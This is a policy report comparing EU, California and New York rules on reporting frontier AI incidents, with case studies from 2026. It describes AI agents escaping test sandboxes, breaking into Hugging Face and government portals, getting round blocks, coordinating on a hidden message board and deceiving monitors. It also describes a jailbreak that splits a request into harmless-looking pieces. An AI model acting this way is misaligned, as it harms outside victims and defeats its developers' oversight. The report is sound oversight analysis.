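The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

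- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

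"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

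Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarizes the definition slightly more broadly than the enacted text, which requires death or injury, by also counting a loss of control that causes major property damage. According to GovAI, California officials judged the Hugging Face break-in to be below the reporting threshold, which is consistent with the enacted definition. An AI agent can break into a company and steal its data without triggering the duty, as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below the catastrophic level.

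The clause on deception is the most useful part of the definition because it applies before any harm has occurred. No other clause would require a developer to tell the state that its model had learned to deceive it. But the duty arises only if the developer notices the deception and judges that it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police or a public safety agency. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns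 more, but it does not have to.

Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. California could learn from these summaries about models that have not been released to customers, although each developer decides what its assessment contains.

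California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A report could therefore reach CAISI through California. The list does not include other developers or foreign governments, so another company with the same weakness might not hear about it.

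Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. A lawsuit by the state would deter them more because it would make the incident public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and its final definition of a critical safety incident follows California's. Large developers must report these incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. They have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for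 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company that already summarises the risks of internal use for California will presumably send New York much the same text each quarter. New York would then get less new information than you would expect from the number of its rules, but its office will be able to compare developers and ask questions.

Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. Audits can uncover a weakness that a developer has not recognised or has chosen not to report. Audits come too late to replace incident notices, because the victims of a break-in need help within days.

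| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cyber breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Follows California |
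| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Required follow-up | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | None; amendments are optional | The office can ask questions |
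| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Employees who report

When a law relies on companies to report on themselves, employees are often the only people who know if a company fails to do so. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

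Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give the employee who raised one monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The law's weakness is that these protections don't cover every employee. A salesperson or an ordinary programmer who comes across an unreported incident may have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

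The RAISE Act has no equivalent to SB 53's whistleblower protections. New York's general labour law already forbids employers from punishing workers who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. That law covers more kinds of staff than SB 53 but does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Code lists the absence of retaliation as one sign of a "healthy risk culture", which is a weaker commitment than a ban on retaliation. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can write to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office also takes complaints from companies that build products on another company's model. The complaints tool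 for the public requires senders to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of model providers.

Anonymity may protect an engineer in San Francisco more than the European directive does. California law governs her employment contract, so the directive might do little for her if she were fired.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in annual revenue has signed the European Code and sells an AI agent based on its newest model, which it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A client in France uses the agent to book medical check-ups for its staff. When a hospital in Lyon has no free appointments, the agent finds a leaked password, enters the hospital's booking system and deletes other patients' appointments to make room. Nobody told it to do this. The hospital restores its records from backups at a cost of €400,000, and no one is hurt.

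At 10 a.m. California time on Wednesday, March 3, 2027, the developer's security team discovers from its logs that its model was responsible. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office must receive an initial report by Monday, March 8. The developer would name the hospital, describe how the agent got in, say that it has cancelled the agent's access, and perhaps recommend that the French authorities warn other hospitals. It can explain later why the model behaved this way.

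If the developer files on March 8 and the case is still open, the first update is due by April 5. If it fixes the problem on April 16, the final report with the root cause is due by June 15.

The developer does not have to report the failure to California or New York, because nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer. Officials in Brussels would therefore have a detailed account of a failure at a San Francisco company, while officials in Sacramento might learn of it from the press. The developer could still tell them voluntarily.

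The table shows how small changes in the facts would alter these duties. The developer makes its discovery at the same hour in each case.

| What happened | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent also changes a prescription, and a patient falls ill | Initial report by March 8, under the deadline for cyber breaches | Report by March 18 | Report by 10 a.m. California time on March 6 |
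| The agent permanently disables part of a power grid, and no one is hurt | Initial report by March 5 | Nothing, unless the damage passes $1 billion | Nothing, with the same exception |
| A monitor stops the agent before it enters the hospital's system | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent deceives the developer's monitors in ordinary use, showing a greater catastrophic risk, and causes no harm | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report | Report by March 18 | Report by 10 a.m. California time on March 6 |
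| An unreleased model breaks into the hospital during an internal test, and no one is hurt | Disputed; reporting by March 8 is the safe course | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first case, California's 24-hour rule would also apply if other patients were still in danger from altered prescriptions. The developer would then have to alert a suitable authority by 10 a.m. on March 4, well before it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

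In California, the duty to report depends on the cause of the harm as well as the harm itself. If a criminal had ordered the agent to change the prescription, the developer could argue that the model had obeyed its user and that nobody had lost control of it, so it might not have to report the incident to the state. In Europe the developer would still have to report it, because the Code covers harm that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

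A developer that had not signed the Code could also more easily justify not reporting the original break-in. The Act's own definition does not mention cyber breaches, so the company could argue that €400,000 of repairs and some lost appointments were not "serious harm". The AI Office might disagree, but it could only challenge the company if it learned of the incident.

### Speed and candour

The usual objection to short deadlines is that a company reports before it understands what happened. It may blame the wrong model or miss a second victim, and officials may act on the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly warned against timelines that assume the investigation is finished.

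The European Code largely avoids the problem by splitting the report in two. In the initial report, the company must say what happened, who was affected and what it is doing in response, but it can leave gaps. It has until 60 days after the incident is resolved to explain the cause. An incomplete report within five days is much more useful to a hospital with a leaked password than a complete one after two months. California requires so little information that 15 days seems generous, but the company must also explain why the incident qualifies, and lawyers can take longer to answer that question than engineers take to describe the incident.

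The Forum also worries that companies will say less if a regulator can use a report to penalise them, and this worry is harder to answer. To reassure signatories, the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice, but compares it to the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The Code's statement does not promise immunity, and the AI Office could still use what it learns.

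Without a legal duty, though, a company chooses when to speak, and it has good reason to wait until it has a reassuring story. Voluntary contact did help in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both told Commission officials about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to the officials' account in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. But this is poor evidence of what the companies would have done without a duty, because they already had one in Europe and knew that enforcement would begin within days.

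OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face break-in. It did not file one on its agents' activity at RubyGems, an online software registry, or on their use of a German-language website as an improvised message board, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. That may be a fair reading of an unclear law, and OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws at RubyGems. Still, the case shows that a reporting deadline makes little difference while the company itself decides whether an incident triggers it.

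A clearer threshold would therefore help more than a shorter deadline. The Commission could publish examples of reportable break-ins and state that unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems must be reported regardless of the cost of repairs. To encourage reporting, it could also reserve its heavier fines for companies that hide incidents and be lenient with companies whose honest early reports turn out to be wrong.

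Only individual cases, such as OpenAI's, have become public, so there are no public totals yet for judging how well these duties work. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first total could well be zero because the state's threshold is so high, even after a year in which AI agents broke into several companies.

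## Incidents that governments and victims learned of late

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the systems of outside organisations during tests or training. Some victims learned of the developer's role within days and others after months. In some cases the developer had not noticed what its agents were doing, and in others it had noticed but kept quiet while it investigated. Better monitoring helps a developer detect such incidents sooner, but a promise or a law about disclosing incidents makes a difference only after the developer has detected one.

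### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a portal where researchers can look up aggregate Medicare statistics. On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), OpenAI had an agent research spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent tried to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

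Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on November 23.

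OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after June 18. It emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI explained that one of its models had read parts of some internal files, and offered evidence and a briefing. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and the agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

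Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the incident "low" in impact. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, held a formal meeting about it on September 18. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident the next day, nine days after the email. A member of Gallagher's staff had just asked whether the institute was involved and suggested informing it on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

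OpenAI's email reached the people who could repair the portal, and they acted on the day they confirmed the flaw. But they treated the incident as a technical fault in an old statistics site. Someone in a minister's office would probably have seen it as a foreign company's AI breaking into a government system, and would have called the prime minister's office sooner.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in on September 24. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he complained about the delay and called OpenAI's use of a public mailbox unacceptable. OpenAI had known for at least four weeks before it sent the email, so the complaint was fair. However, his own government caused much of the two-week delay between the email and his announcement. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, had told the minister's office that he would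 ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement", and one of Gallagher's staff was asking whether the company planned to go public.

### Australia's findings and OpenAI's reply

Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent but the agent had found a way around the blocks. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself was not compromised. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records.

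Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles also said OpenAI's contacts with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. The government gave this reassurance before it knew the extent of the problem. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

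Australia set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with the Signals Directorate and started considering whether anyone had broken the law. It also ordered a rapid review of how agencies handle such incidents. Information Age reported that the affair had given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

OpenAI replied at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, so the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He opened with an apology and admitted that OpenAI's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

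According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI delayed speaking to the affected organisations because it first wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon added that its staff wrote to technical staff rather than ministers because they saw the break-in as "a technical situation".

A reasonable wish to get the facts right does not explain four weeks of silence. Services Australia could have started its own checks in August, and once it did start, it confirmed the flaw within days. Meanwhile, the portal stayed online with a weakness that criminals might have found.

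Kwon also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore depended on the company that caused the incident to report it. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a requirement because it would set "clear expectations", and that the company had been trying to invent a standard for itself.

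### Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The agents attacked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI had already received warnings. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert in June also failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 5, the security team opened an incident because the agents had overloaded an internal service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations after the team made repairs.

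*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the companies' contacts from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19 OpenAI spotted suspicious activity in its own systems and began stopping the evaluation, which was still running three days after Hugging Face's public notice. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

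OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own model. In its written account, OpenAI credits its own investigation with making the connection. This is compatible with Willison's version, since the investigators had found the credentials, but OpenAI might have taken longer without Hugging Face's answer. For four days each company had evidence that the other needed. They were in contact on July 16 but didn't combine that evidence, apparently because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

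Hugging Face's first notice was incomplete and partly wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the revisions. On July 16 the company reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still checking the effect on customers. On July 27 it added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content. It later corrected the attack's duration, and on July 30 it corrected its statements about third parties.

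These corrections support giving notice early. The July 16 notice let customers start checking their own accounts and prompted OpenAI to get in touch the same day. A notice on July 30 would have been more accurate, but everyone who needed it would have received it two weeks later.

### Detecting late and telling late

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30. Claude models had left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three victims and dates the earliest test to April.

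In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's April tests suggest that this was not the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and breaking into real systems, although *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, describes it as the first.

The table gives the dates for each case, including a later break-in by an OpenAI agent that affected the government of New South Wales.

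| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim or a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files, June 18 | By August 12, up to 55 days later | September 10, at least 29 days after discovery | September 24, by Albanese |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20, nine days after the attack began | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
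| Claude models enter three organisations, from April | Before July 30 | European Commission officials before July 30; victims unclear | July 30 |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI agent hack affecting New South Wales, around the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By October 6, at the hearing |

About two-thirds of the Medicare delay passed before OpenAI noticed anything. Even if the company had emailed Services Australia on August 12, the agency would have learned of the break-in eight weeks after it happened. A statutory deadline that runs from discovery, as Europe's does, could have removed most of the last four weeks of the delay but none of the first eight.

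OpenAI told Hugging Face almost as soon as it knew, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. OpenAI took a month to tell Services Australia, which did not already know it was a victim. Two cases are too few to establish that a company moves faster when the victim already knows, but it has an obvious incentive to do so.

More old incidents are likely to emerge. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so some victims may hear about a break-in almost a year late. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, in which its models read about 50 petabytes of data. By October 6 it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

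These late notices are still useful. The Medicare portal had the same weakness in September as in June, and the repair protected it from other attackers too. However, a victim may no longer have the logs needed to check the developer's account of what the agent saw.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet. California's officials had earlier judged that the attack fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law, so a state can sue over an incident that the company had no duty to report.

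Outside testers, rather than developers, sometimes discover an incident. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. A tester that finds such an incident could warn the victim directly, but first has to know whether its contract with the developer allows that.

Australia also wanted to know whether Anthropic's agents had entered its systems. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no such case. This answer was more useful than a bare denial, but the committee had no easy way to check it because the transcripts belong to Anthropic.

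### What OpenAI missed, and why

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's explanation was partly that it had not run its monitoring software on the evaluations involved in the attack. It used this software, which checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents.

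OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. The alert would also have come more than six weeks after a team first saw agents reaching the internet.

Staff saw odd behaviour in May, but word of it didn't reach the people who decided in July to restart the evaluations. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong, they are expected to pause the activity.

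Training had also made the agents harder to stop. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded them for getting around the limits of their environment. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. This may prevent some break-ins, but it will not help anyone detect those that still occur.

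### METR's independent investigation

After OpenAI admitted responsibility in July, executives at other AI companies demanded more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. On August 26 OpenAI published 37 pages and the two nonprofits published 91.

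METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. This finding, from people outside OpenAI who had examined the agents' messages and reasoning, supports Delangue's belief that the company had no malicious intent.

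However, the three investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed important details or was wrong. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine's choice of emphasis may not be neutral, but the investigators themselves acknowledged these limits.

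The short period under review is a more important limit for judging the delays. OpenAI asked the independent reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out the warnings in May and June, the days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the Medicare break-in. The public has an independent account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what, and when.

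METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

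By early October METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents as well. Its proposed method for such work includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying how training might have encouraged the behaviour. Interviews would help most to explain a delay, because a transcript of an agent's actions doesn't show which manager heard about them.

### Promises to tell victims sooner

At the Sydney hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims at once, even before it fully understood an incident, and keep them updated. He said it would also monitor models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for any unexpected use of the internet. He said this was how OpenAI had alerted New South Wales within 48 hours.

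In September OpenAI had also given itself deadlines for telling the public about incidents, though it still decides when an incident is ready to disclose. According to news reports that a member of Gallagher's staff quoted in an email, the company would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve.

The New South Wales notice is a good sign, and it came far faster than the one about Medicare. But OpenAI sent it about a week after Albanese's public complaint and days before Kwon had to face the inquiry. A better test of the promise would be how quickly the company notifies a small business whose case has drawn no public attention.

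### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He promised them "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can find unreported incidents only if they can see the relevant records and speak to the relevant staff.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies had already agreed in December 2025 to run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

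On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from the AI evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

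Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the top level so far. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit at the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. It is in early talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which was itself the victim of an incident it learned of late.

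METR published its first results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and described in general terms what was missing, so readers have some idea of how much they must take on trust.

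OpenAI has moved more slowly. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. It has six people and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
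- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This work is useful, but the assessors still lack employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and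 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length, thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Those practices include the promise to notify victims at once.

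OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may also make its staff less willing to tell assessors about unreported break-ins, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

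By December 2026, Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun short pilots with a narrower scope. Neither arrangement is designed to warn victims. An assessor who found another Medicare case would need to be free to tell Services Australia that week, because a published report might come months later. METR had asked to study OpenAI's internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase covers a training run.

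## Competing developers sharing warnings with each other

A weakness in one company's model often also exists in its rivals' models, because developers build and train them in similar ways. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's with a few changes. Between April and July 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all escaped from tests and got into other organisations' systems. Engineers at a rival can act on a warning about such a problem immediately, often faster than a government office could. But sending the warning helps a competitor and exposes the sender's mistakes.

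### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to warn each other about problems specific to frontier AI. It is voluntary, so it gives members a protected way to send a warning but does not oblige them to send one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

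- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act on its own

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice would not obviously fit any of these. The Forum chose a narrow scope so that warnings would reach the technical teams that could act on them.

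Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, which the Forum set out in May 2026. These include improving safeguards, detecting attacks, testing models, planning for incidents and generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap. If Google sends OpenAI a jailbreak, OpenAI can train its own model to resist it, but cannot use it in a sales pitch to show that Google's model is unsafe. This limit is harder to apply to knowledge than to files, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model failed will remember it when she designs her next product.

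The limits also protect intellectual property and reduce the risk of breaking competition law. A company can describe a jailbreak or an attacker without sharing its model's weights, training methods or prices. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive category, because a company that tells a rival what an unreleased model can do also reveals how good its next product will be.

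### From the finder to a rival's repair

Suppose an engineer at Google finds that the company's model will write ransomware if she splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. She sends the prompts and the model's answers through the Forum's confidential channel. OpenAI's safety staff try the prompts on their own models, and some work. They use the prompts to train a classifier, check that it also blocks variations, and search their logs for customers who have already tried the trick. The exchange doesn't require Google to reveal how its safeguards work or OpenAI to describe its repair.

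OpenAI's staff also have to decide how urgent the warning is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a first version of a common scale, open for comment until December 21, 2026. The scale's four criteria closely match those in Anthropic's earlier draft scale. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

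A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model does not. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

The best-documented warning from one member about another's model went to the government instead. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, and Amazon's chief executive took it to the treasury secretary. Anthropic does not say in its account whether Amazon had told it first. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises a Politico report in which a source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details. If the source is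 right, Amazon was responding to a request from officials, which would make its decision to go to the government less surprising.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that shows how a flaw could be exploited. Defenders often use such code themselves. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw the findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Engineers at the two companies could have discussed this within hours. Instead, the warning led to the export controls that took both models offline.

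There was also a case for telling the government, because a developer with a new product to protect might play down a dangerous flaw, and Amazon could not force Anthropic to fix anything. Amazon could have sent the findings to Anthropic and the government at the same time, so that Anthropic could start the repair while officials judged the danger. Someone also has to read such warnings promptly. After the dispute, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

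### What the first year achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared all three kinds of information. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used their information-sharing agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped pass on Anthropic's findings about jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse to researchers at other member companies.

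This is the Forum's own account, and its members fund its work. The Forum does not publish the number of warnings, how long recipients took to respond or how often a company refused to share. It also gives no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals and the median time from warning to fix without revealing any technique. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two send most of the warnings.

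Events in the summer of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the channel works well. Agents that escape from tests fall within the agreement, since the Forum lists model autonomy as a capability of concern. Yet after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack in July, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more detail. Some of them may have worked for companies outside the Forum, and OpenAI was still investigating. But a channel that worked well should have given its members enough detail to check their own tests.

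### Sharing evidence of copying

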